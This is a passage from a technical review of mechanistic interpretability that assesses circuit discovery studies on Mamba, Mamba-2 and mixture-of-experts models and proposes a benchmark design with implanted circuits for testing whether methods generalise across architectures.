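*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) makes the boldest claim about architecture. It compares three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The tasks were IOI, induction (predicting the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one), and recalling facts such as capital cities. For each task, Venkatesh ablated heads one at a time, starting with those whose removal hurt performance most, until performance had fallen by 80%.

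| Model | IOI | Induction | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 or 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The factual recall counts use facts that every model in the family can recall. Pythia-160M can't do the induction task, so its entry doesn't describe a circuit.

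Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits in far fewer heads, and that this makes large models easier to study. He also reports a sudden change in Qwen2.5, where factual recall depends on eight heads in the smallest model and one in the larger two. But the paper's results table and another sentence in its text both give one head for all three sizes.

The paper has some evidence that the location changes with model size. Ablating layer 0 reduced factual accuracy by 36.4% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model, 97.2% in the middle one and 92.8% in the largest. However, one passage in the paper attributes these figures to ablating a single shared head, and another attributes them to ablating every head in the layer.

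The ablations being compared also affect different numbers of query heads. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, six query heads share each key-value head, so one ablation affects 6 of 336 query heads, or 1.8%. The two ablations in Pythia-1.4B affect 2 of 384 heads, or 0.5%. By this measure, Pythia has the more concentrated IOI circuit.

The result for induction could also reverse if we compare the share of query heads affected instead of the number of ablations. Six ablations in Qwen2.5-1.5B affect up to 36 query heads (11%), while 22 ablations in Pythia-1.4B affect 6%. For factual recall, the gap remains large, with 1.8% affected in Qwen and 13% in Pythia.

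But for this task, Venkatesh had Pythia complete ordinary sentences and Qwen2.5 answer questions. The families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and Venkatesh acknowledges that he can't fully separate these differences from the effect of attention.

The single heads in Qwen2.5 may not be circuits for these tasks. In the two larger models, the most important head is in layer 0 for both IOI and factual recall. If every later layer depends on that head's output, removing it could break almost any task. As a control, Venkatesh ablated a random head in a middle layer, which did no damage. A better control would remove the layer 0 head and test an unrelated ability.

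How easily a task breaks is weak evidence of how accurately a method can find its circuit. A method could recover all 50 heads of a spread-out circuit, or miss the one head that another circuit depends on. Venkatesh had no ground-truth circuits to check against, so his study compares models but doesn't measure circuit recovery.

### What replaces heads and edges in Mamba

In Mamba, which has no attention heads, information from earlier tokens arrives in two ways. A convolution in each layer mixes in the last few tokens, and a recurrent state carries information over longer distances. For one channel and one entry of the state, the update is:

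hₜ = exp(−aΔₜ) · hₜ₋₁ + Δₜ Bₜ xₜ

yₜ = Cₜ hₜ + D xₜ

Here xₜ is the input after the convolution, hₜ is the state, yₜ is the output, and a and D are learned constants. Bₜ controls what the current token writes to the state, and Cₜ controls what the layer reads from it. The gate Δₜ controls how much of the old state the layer keeps. If a is 1, a gate of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old state, while a gate of 3 keeps only 5% and writes the new input much more strongly. Δₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ all depend on the input, so the model can keep a name in its state and ignore the words after it.

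The first version of Mamba computes a separate gate for each channel. Mamba-2 groups channels into heads that share a gate, so researchers usually study channels in the first version and heads in the second. Unlike attention heads, Mamba-2 heads don't attend to earlier tokens.

Edges are easier to carry over. Mamba's layers add their outputs to a residual stream, as a transformer's do, so researchers can change what one layer receives from another:

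patched input to layer j = input − output of layer i + corrupted output of layer i

The 370-million-parameter version of Mamba has 48 layers. With the embedding and the final output, its graph has 50 nodes, and connecting every pair gives 1,225 edges. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, but its graph has about 32,000 edges because researchers split each layer into heads and other parts. Precision isn't comparable between graphs of such different sizes, as with the Pythia models compared earlier.

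### The IOI circuit in Mamba

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) used this graph to study the 370-million-parameter model. The prompts name three people and then repeat two of the names, so the model must predict the third, which it does about 96% of the time.

Several experiments suggested that layer 39 was important. Patching its input or removing its output greatly reduced performance. Another experiment blocked every layer from moving task-relevant information between tokens, then restored layers one at a time until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was always among the restored layers, while layer 0 was needed in only 18% of cases.

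They then patched parts of layer 39 separately and found that its convolution moves information about each name one token forward before writing it to the state. To test how the state's input encodes names, they averaged the activations for each name, then subtracted the original name's average and added another name's. This switched the model's answer to the intended name more than 95% of the time.

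Automated methods ran on Mamba with modest changes. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used a version of EAP with integrated gradients to find the smallest set of edges that gave 85% accuracy. They then split the layers into finer parts and used ACDC to prune the circuit, which had 88% accuracy on new prompts after pruning. ACDC also found the convolution that moves names forward.

One check suggests that some of the edges may be false positives. A version of EAP that scores each token position separately kept edges from layer 39 at several positions. Removing these edges everywhere except at the final token reduced accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso note that a backup mechanism could also explain this result.

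The study shows that circuit methods can find a working circuit in Mamba and that manual and automated analysis agree on an important part of it. But both use patching, so their agreement isn't an independent check. The true circuit isn't known, so the study can't show what share of its edges the methods found.

### Two sets of heads in Mamba-2

In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) tested the common shortcut of treating the components that respond most strongly to something as the circuit. They studied the "state sink", Mamba's tendency to open its gates unusually wide on boundary tokens, such as line breaks and the start-of-text marker.

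Heads in Mamba-2 were chosen in two ways. The first set contains "specialists", whose gates open much wider than usual on the beginning marker but not on other boundary tokens. The second set contains the heads with the highest activations. In the model with 2.7 billion parameters, each set has 254 heads, and only 13 heads are in both.

Jiang and Zhang removed each set, then repeated the test after leaving out the heads that both sets share. The table shows how much the model's prediction loss rose, minus the rise from removing an equal number of random heads:

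| Model and tokens predicted | Specialists | Highest activation | Specialists without shared heads | Highest activation without shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, start of text | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, line breaks | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, start of text | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, line breaks | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

Both full sets matter in every row, and Jiang and Zhang conclude that the mechanism has no unique location. But without the shared heads, the last row is the only one where both sets do more damage than random heads. In the third row, the 13 shared heads account for almost all of the high-activation set's effect.

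The last row is better evidence that each way of choosing heads has low recall than that the model has two complete circuits. If either circuit could do the job alone, removing one should do little damage, because the other could still do it. Removing either set does large damage, which is what we would expect if both belong to one larger mechanism.

Jiang and Zhang also found that the signal used to choose the specialists didn't cause most of their effect. Changing the specialists' gates changed the loss by at most 0.16, while removing their output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3. In the first version of Mamba, changing the gates had a much larger effect on predictions at the start of a text. However, one of the two gate interventions sets the whole gate to zero in the first version but leaves a learned constant in place in Mamba-2, so an intervention with the same name can be a different test in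 another architecture.

One proposed explanation is that Mamba-2's shared gates cause the problem, because one gate has to respond to several kinds of boundary token. The chosen channels in the original Mamba and the chosen heads in four Pythia transformers also had more effect than random ones, but without the same overlapping structure.

The results of their test of retrieving a fact from a long text don't fully fit this explanation. Removing the specialist channels from the first version of Mamba reduced its success from 30 out of 30 to zero, but so did removing other channels with similarly strong activations. In Mamba-2, removing the specialist heads also eliminated retrieval, but removing other strongly activated heads did almost no harm. The first version of Mamba therefore relies on more than one set of channels for this task, even though its channels don't share gates.

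These results all measure the effects of removing components. They show that activation strength is an unreliable guide to a circuit, but they can't show how much of the true circuit either set contains.

### Comparing features in Mamba and transformers

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) compared SAE features from Mamba-130m and Pythia-70m in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*. They ran both models on the same 10 million tokens of Wikipedia and recorded which tokens each feature fired on. They matched each Mamba feature to the Pythia feature whose tokens overlapped most with its own, as measured by the Jaccard index.

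A reported 99.98% of Mamba features are "aligned" with a Pythia feature, but the threshold for alignment is low. A pair counts as aligned if its overlap index is above 0.35, and the highest index for any pair was 0.41. If two features fire equally often, an index of 0.35 means each fires on only 52% of the tokens where the other does.

The result also lacks a chance baseline. Two unrelated features that each fire on half of all tokens would have an index of about 0.33. Real features may fire much less often, in which case 0.35 would be further above chance. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they took their thresholds from the data and that comparing random pairs would give a better standard.

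The dictionaries also differed in size, with 12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia. The larger Pythia dictionary gives each Mamba feature more chances of a good match. It also leaves at least 20,480 Pythia features that aren't the best match for any Mamba feature, and the 99.98% figure doesn't include them.

The unequal dictionary sizes also weaken the study's main claim about a difference between the models. One Mamba feature fired on web addresses, table timestamps and school grades, while its closest match in Pythia fired only on the timestamps. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba's fixed-size state forces it to combine unrelated patterns, but they present this as a hypothesis based on one pair of features. A smaller dictionary could also cause a feature to combine unrelated patterns.

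This study measures similarity. As with repeated SAE runs on one model, even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the features are correct.

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked for parts of Mamba's activations that vary strongly with its gates, then kept those whose removal hurt predictions. Their procedure selected 668 of 768 parts (87%) in Mamba-130M, although they describe Mamba as routing information through a small number of such parts.

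Mohan and colleagues also removed parts related to factual knowledge from Mamba and GPT-2 Small and measured perplexity, which rises as a model assigns less probability to the right answer. Across nine kinds of fact, perplexity rose by 46% to 475% in Mamba. In GPT-2 Small, the change ranged from −45% to +22%, and perplexity fell for seven of the nine. They infer that Mamba stores knowledge in fewer, overlapping parts. But the parts removed from GPT-2 Small may not have been the ones it needed, since removing them usually improved its predictions.

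In a stronger test of the Mamba analysis, amplifying the selected activations raised performance by an average of 8.27% across seven state-space models and six benchmarks. This shows that the selected activations affect behaviour, but not that the method found all the important activations or excluded unimportant ones.

Some tools for reading activations seem to need adjusting for each architecture. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) tested the Jacobian lens on six kinds of task, including multi-step questions and typo correction, and scored it by how reliably the target appeared among its top readings. In Mamba-2, a version of the lens that reads the recurrent state did better than the logit lens and a trained variant of the logit lens on all six. On multi-step questions, it scored 0.56, compared with 0.38 for the logit lens. When the researchers shuffled the state's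 coordinates first, the score fell to 0.02.

In Pythia-2.8B, the Jacobian lens also did better on all six tasks when it read the residual stream, but in Nemotron, another model in the study, it beat the logit lens on only one. Of the feature studies here, this one comes closest to scoring a tool against known answers in several architectures. But the targets come from the tasks, so a low score could mean that the lens failed or that the model never represented the target.

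### Mixture-of-experts models

Circuit discovery is harder in a mixture-of-experts model because each token can take many paths. In Command A+, an open model with 218 billion parameters, a router chooses eight of 128 experts for each token. There are about 1.4 trillion possible combinations, and the combination can change from one layer to the next. Barez and colleagues point out that these paths enlarge the search space even though each token uses only a few experts.

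Routing could also mislead gradient-based methods. Suppose a router gives two experts scores of 2.0 and 1.9 and runs only the higher one. A patch that lowers the first score by 0.2 causes the second expert to run instead, which may change the output a lot. EAP would probably miss this, because it estimates the patch's effect from a change too small to switch experts.

*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) tested whether experts are natural units by switching off groups of experts in Command A+, with the groups fixed in advance. It concludes that the experts' apparent modularity mostly disappears under this test. The fact that a router often sends mathematics to certain experts is therefore weak evidence that those experts form a circuit for mathematics.

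This study measured the effects of removing experts but had no known circuit to compare the results against. None of the circuit benchmarks described so far includes a mixture-of-experts model, so there is no evidence about how many true edges current methods would find in one.

### Known answers outside transformers

*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) comes close to providing a known circuit for Mamba. It designs a circuit for a task in which the model reads key-value pairs and must later return the value for a given key, then looks for the same computation in a simplified Mamba model trained on the task.

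The study compares combinations of weights that stay the same when one matrix rotates the activations and the next rotates them back. Such rotations change the individual weights but not the computation, so comparing the weights directly wouldn't work. The study finds the designed pattern in the trained model. A discovery method could be scored against this circuit, but the study doesn't do so, and it covers only one architecture.

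*Refit the Probe* (2026) trained Mamba and transformers on the same tasks with known rules, such as parity (whether a sequence has an odd number of 1s) and matching brackets. It tested how well a classifier could read the relevant variable from each layer.

On the parity task, the variable was hard to read in Mamba until the last of four layers, where the average score jumped from 0.45 to nearly 1. In the transformer, the score rose gradually. On the bracket task, the variable was readable almost immediately in the transformer but became readable layer by layer in Mamba. So how early a variable becomes readable depends on both the architecture and the task.

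Comparing models on the same task is better than comparing two unrelated language models. But we can know the task's rule without knowing a model's circuit, because a network can follow the rule in different ways. The models may behave differently too. On bracket sequences of length 120, Mamba was about 15 percentage points more accurate than the transformer. The study also tested whether information could be read from the models, not which components and edges used it.

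The models whose circuits we know best are still the small transformers in InterpBench and its extensions. Geiger and colleagues trained three very different architectures to follow chosen programs, but they didn't test circuit discovery methods on those models. Even for ordinary transformers, Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit.

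## How could a study show that results carry over to a new architecture?

Researchers could train networks with different architectures to follow the same program. They could then run the same discovery methods on every network and check whether the results on some architectures predict the results on another. Nobody appears to have published such a study, although researchers have tried many of its steps separately.

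### Three claims that can come apart

Results can carry over to a new architecture in three senses. A method can stay as accurate, which matters to someone who already uses it. The ranking of methods can stay the same, which matters to someone choosing between them. A proxy score such as faithfulness can still track how much of the true circuit a method recovers, which matters to someone studying an ordinary language model, whose true circuit is unknown.

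Suppose methods A and B have recalls of 0.80 and 0.60 on a transformer, and their circuits have faithfulness scores of 0.90 and 0.70. Here are three invented outcomes on Mamba:

| Outcome on Mamba | Recall (A, B) | Faithfulness (A, B) | A's accuracy | Order | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods get worse | 0.40, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.30 | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| B improves | 0.80, 0.90 | 0.90, 0.95 | Holds | Fails | Holds |
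| Faithfulness misleads | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.70, 0.90 | Holds | Holds | Fails |

Tan and colleagues measured both the proxy, CMD, and average precision on the same 16 small transformers with known circuits. Across their eight methods, including a version of Graph Circuit Learning without the exchange between edges, the rank correlation between the two scores is 0.71. CMD is therefore a fairly good guide to average precision on these networks, but the two scores sometimes rank methods differently. For example, component-based subnetwork probing had the worst average precision (0.35, against 0.49 for plain EAP) but a better CMD than EAP. To test whether the proxy carries over, researchers would calculate the same correlation on Mamba networks with known circuits.

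### A design in seven steps

1. Write several programs and implant each one in every architecture. Strict IIT is one way to do this. Geiger and colleagues used plain IIT on three architectures, but gave each a different task. Sun and Toneva implanted the same programs in many transformers, with two to six layers and two to eight attention heads. Implanting one program in a transformer, an LSTM and Mamba is still a proposal. If a program can't be implanted in one architecture, the study should drop it from all of them, so that the methods face the same programs everywhere.

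2. Check each circuit with interventions that neither the training nor the methods use. Gupta and colleagues used averages to check the InterpBench transformers. Some discovery methods also use averages, so those would need a different check, such as reading the weights of a small network. Nobody seems to have done this step in full for several architectures.

3. Define units that exist in every architecture, such as the input to a layer at a particular token. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, intervened on such units in seven architectures. Using them to score discovery methods is a proposal. The share of candidates that are true should also be the same in each architecture, because it affects precision.

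4. Match training and task accuracy. Arora and colleagues gave every architecture the same data and number of passes through it, and searched for a good learning rate for each. Some architectures still learned the task better than others, so they matched the training but not the accuracy. A study could also report results for only the programs that every architecture learns almost perfectly.

5. Train several networks for each program and architecture, starting from different random weights. Sun and Toneva did this, but only with transformers. Tan and colleagues used five random seeds, but these varied the discovery method and not the network it was analysing.

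6. Report a random baseline for each architecture. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random ones that had the same number of edges, and every circuit beat all 100. Seth and colleagues included random baselines for six transformer families. Both studies compared how well circuits preserve behaviour. With a known circuit, researchers could also report the precision and recall of random circuits.

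7. Hold out one architecture. Researchers would choose every setting on the other architectures, publish their predictions, and only then test the last one. A useful prediction has to be specific enough to fail, such as "method A will rank first, with a recall between 0.70 and 0.90". Tan and colleagues held out groups of related programs in this way. Holding out an architecture is a proposal.

### Units can hide a mechanism

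Arora and colleagues' results show why the third step is difficult. They trained small networks to read a list of keys and values and return the value for one key. After "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", for example, the answer is 3. They corrupted the first C, which removed the information needed to answer. They then restored the original activation at one token, just before the second layer. The table shows the average probability of the correct answer for the widest networks:

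| Architecture | Original | Key corrupted | Restored at the value (3) | Restored at the query (final C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0% | 4.8% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |

The Based architecture combines short convolutions with linear attention. In both Based and the attention network, the first layer attaches the key to its value and a later layer retrieves the value, a two-step process called induction. In Mamba, the value reaches the final token before the second layer, so Mamba seems to retrieve it in one step.

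When Arora and colleagues intervened inside Mamba's first layer, they found two steps, in which a short convolution usually carries information about the key forward to the next key in the list and the recurrent state then handles retrieval. A study that used only whole layers as units would have missed this. Researchers should therefore score methods on the shared units first, then on finer units within each architecture. Precision on the finer units wouldn't be comparable between architectures, because each architecture would have a different number of candidate units.

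### An invented example with a reversal

Suppose researchers implant a circuit with 20 true links in a transformer, an LSTM and Mamba, with the same number of candidate links in each. Three methods get these invented scores, with recall before precision:

| Method | Transformer | LSTM | Mamba | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.50 / 0.83 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.60 / 0.75 | 0.70 |
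| C | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Average recall | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

A ranks first, first and third by recall, for an average rank of 1.67, compared with 2 for B and 2.33 for C. A therefore looks like the best method by both average rank and average recall, even though it finds the fewest true links on Mamba.

The rank correlation reveals the reversal. If d is the difference between a method's ranks on two architectures and n is the number of methods, then:

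ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The methods have the same ranking on the transformer and the LSTM, so ρ = 1. Between the transformer and Mamba, the methods' ranks differ by −2, 0 and 2, so ρ = 1 − 48/24 = −1. A real study would need more than three methods, because two random orderings of three methods match one time in six.

The method-by-architecture interaction measures how far a score departs from what the averages would predict:

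interaction = score − method's average − architecture's average + overall average

For A on Mamba, the interaction is 0.50 − 0.75 − 0.60 + 0.70 = −0.15. For C on Mamba, it is 0.70 − 0.65 − 0.60 + 0.70 = +0.15. Mamba is harder than the other architectures on average, but A does worse there than the average drop would explain, and C does better. B's interaction is zero on all three architectures, so its lower recall on Mamba matches the average drop.

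However, A has the highest precision on every architecture. On Mamba, it reports only 12 links, of which 10 are correct, while C reports 20, of which 14 are correct. A's low recall on Mamba could therefore come from a cut-off that is too strict. Researchers could check this by making every method report 20 links.

### Why more prompts can't replace more networks

Running a method on more prompts gives a better estimate of its accuracy on one network. It doesn't show how much the accuracy varies between networks of the same architecture. If researchers test n networks with m prompts each, the standard error of the average recall is roughly:

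standard error = √(s²_network / n + s²_prompt / (nm))

Here s_network is the standard deviation between networks, and s_prompt is the standard deviation between prompts. Suppose these are 0.10 and 0.20. With 10,000 prompts on one network, the standard error is 0.100, and adding more prompts cannot bring it below 0.10. With 100 prompts on each of ten networks, it is 0.032, with a tenth as many prompts in total.

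In the invented example, C's recall on Mamba is 0.20 higher than A's. If the two methods' errors are independent, the standard error of this gap is 0.14 with one network, so the reversal could easily be chance. With ten networks, the standard error is about 0.05.

Networks with the same architecture can also learn different mechanisms. Of ten Mamba networks that learned Arora and colleagues' recall task, nine used the convolution to move the key's information to the next key, while one used it to move the information to the value. The networks also differed in width or learning rate, but a researcher who analysed only the exception would have described Mamba incorrectly.

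Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats each trained model, defined by its architecture, starting weights and training dataset, as one sample from a population. He notes that the models available to researchers aren't a representative sample, since commercial and research interests determine which ones exist. Researchers can avoid this problem by training small networks themselves, but the sample then represents only small networks.

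### When do two networks implement the same algorithm?

The hardest part of the design is deciding whether two networks use the same algorithm, because the answer depends on how detailed the description of the algorithm is. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) gives an example with networks trained on clock arithmetic, such as 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. The networks place the two numbers on a circle. Some then multiply the points' coordinates to add their angles (the "clock" algorithm), while others average the two points and double the angle of the result (the "pizza" algorithm).

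The two algorithms give different scores to a possible answer c. Based on the account in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), the scores for inputs a and b are:

clock: cos(k(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b − c))

The number k sets how quickly the angle grows. If each hour adds 30°, then 3 and 9 are on opposite sides of the circle and their average is at the centre. This makes the first factor in the pizza score zero, so the network has to rely on other values of k for this sum.

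*The Clock and the Pizza* found that networks switch sharply between two algorithms as width and attention strength vary. A change in architecture could therefore change the algorithm, and researchers might mistake this for a change in the interpretability method's accuracy. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network carry out the same abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Both descriptions can be right, so researchers have to choose a level of detail before they define the ground truth.

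Intervention tests alone can't show that results carry over to a new architecture. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that, under mild assumptions, any network can pass as an implementation of any algorithm if researchers can use arbitrarily complex functions to match its activations to the algorithm's variables.

A simple function, such as a linear map, can also make a false explanation look correct. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) invented a false rule of English that masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are". The language model Pythia-1B doesn't follow this rule, but it has one direction that distinguishes the subjects' gender and another that changes the verb. Sutter and colleagues learned a linear map that links the two directions. They could then push the model towards "are" by copying activations from a sentence about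 a woman into one about a man. This also worked on held-out sentences, so testing on new inputs didn't reveal that the model doesn't follow the rule.

Sutter and colleagues found a similar problem with a more plausible algorithm. A slightly more flexible version of distributed alignment search seemed to find the "carry the one" variable in Llama-3.1-8B. When they removed the two dimensions the search had found, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random dimensions left accuracy at 99.1%. They acknowledge that other components might have compensated, but the result is strong evidence that the model doesn't need those dimensions to add.

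Implanting a circuit reduces this risk because researchers choose before training which part of the network will hold each variable. The risk returns if they have to search for the variable afterwards, for example among the directions of Mamba's state. They should then remove the directions they find and check that the network fails in the way the program predicts. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) suggests also testing whether the network can handle new versions of the task that the same algorithm can solve, as it should if it really implements that algorithm.

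### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva's test doesn't require researchers to know what either network's algorithm is. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Since nobody can list all of these networks, they approximate the comparison:

1. Make variants of both networks by changing components that don't affect the behaviour.
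2. Measure how well a linear function can convert one network's activations into another's.
3. Count how often a network is at least as close to its own variant as to the other network.

If the networks work the same way, a network should be closer to its own variant only about half the time. Let s be the total count from n rounds, with one comparison in each direction per round. The score is:

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

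If each network is closer to its own variant in 5 of 10 rounds, then s/n = 1 and the congruity is 1. If each is closer to its own variant in all 10 rounds, then s/n = 2 and the congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva applied this to GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification. Earlier researchers had found that circuits for this task are consistent within each family but differ between the two. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Some pairs from different families scored unexpectedly high, and Sun and Toneva can't fully explain why.

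They also prove that a large difference in representations implies a difference in interpretation:

ε ≥ (d − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (λ + 1)

Here ε bounds the distance between the interpretations and d is the distance between the networks' representations. Each δ measures how poorly a linear function relates a network's layers to its output, Δ bounds the difference between the two outputs, and λ measures how strongly a change in the circuit can shift the representations. The reverse inference, from similar representations to similar algorithms, is weaker because it isn't guaranteed to hold when an interpretation is so abstract that very different networks implement it.

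The method has three limits for a study of architecture. It uses interventions to decide which components don't matter, so it can miss what the discovery methods under test miss. Its theory compares both interpretations within a single architecture, so comparing a transformer with Mamba would require one design that can implement both. Sun and Toneva also tested it only on transformers. Researchers could calibrate it on networks with implanted programs by checking that two networks with different architectures score high when they implement the same program and low when they don't.

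In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues compare two vision models by training one set of features to describe both. The few hundred features that appeared in both models' circuits kept 89% to 98% of the full circuits' accuracy. This is good evidence that the models have a lot in common. But hundreds of other features mattered to only one model's circuit, so the models don't use the set of features in the same way.

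### Trott's five axes

Instead of asking whether two circuits are the same, Trott asks in what respect they correspond. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a researcher who finds that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of Pythia-14M track noun phrases. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the same two heads to do this if someone retrains the model. Trott proposes five axes along which a broader claim might still hold:

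| Axis | What corresponds | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the component does | Removing the noun-phrase heads changes behaviour in the same way in both models |
| Developmental | When it appears in training | Heads that attend to the previous token appear after about 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | Where it is | The noun-phrase heads are about halfway through the layers |
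| Relational | What it works with | Induction heads work together with previous-token heads |
| Configurational | Where its weights lie in the space of possible weights | Noun-phrase heads have weights in the same region |

Trott tested two of the axes on previous-token heads in four sizes of Pythia, with nine random seeds each. The heads appeared at very similar times. For the strongest head in each model, the average correlation between training trajectories was 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. The heads' positions were much less consistent. Even among seeds of Pythia-14M, they appeared sometimes in layer 3 and sometimes in layer 4. Claims about the timing of these heads therefore carry over better than claims about their position.

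Trott identified the heads by where they attend, so the study doesn't show that they have the same effect on predictions. All the models also come from one family and learned from the same data. To extend the comparison to Mamba, researchers could restate the functional, developmental and relational claims without mentioning attention heads. The configurational axis would need a new definition, because weights of different shapes have no shared space in which to compare them.

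The axes describe mechanisms rather than the accuracy of methods, but they could be used to make predictions about the held-out architecture. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) suggests that regularities may hold for a whole class of models even if individual circuits differ. For example, it proposes that mixture-of-experts models with about a billion parameters may build certain circuits on previous-token heads.

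### Are implanted circuits too artificial?

An implanted circuit may not resemble anything a network would learn without help. This is an especially serious problem when comparing architectures, because a program may suit one architecture better than another. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, attention networks learned to do induction in two layers, while Mamba usually did both steps in one. If researchers forced Mamba to use two layers, a method might fail because the circuit is unnatural for Mamba, even if the method works well on circuits Mamba normally learns.

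But what is natural can depend on the task and on small design details. On a harder recall task, in which keys and values aren't always adjacent, Mamba networks without the short convolution learned two-layer induction on their own. Researchers could therefore implant both one-layer and two-layer induction in every architecture and check whether the ranking of the methods changes between them.

If independent checks have confirmed an implanted circuit, a method that misses it fails on at least one network of that architecture. This failure is weaker evidence against the method if the training that implanted the circuit caused it. For example, small gradients in InterpBench's networks may have caused plain EAP to fail. Researchers could look for such problems by training ordinary networks on the same task and comparing their gradients with those of the implanted networks.

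Success on the implanted circuits needs more support, because a method might work only on unusually tidy circuits. In the ordinary networks, researchers could measure the exact effect of each intervention on the shared units and compare it with the effect the method predicts. This would show whether the method also makes accurate predictions about networks that learned their own algorithm, although it wouldn't provide complete ground truth for those networks.
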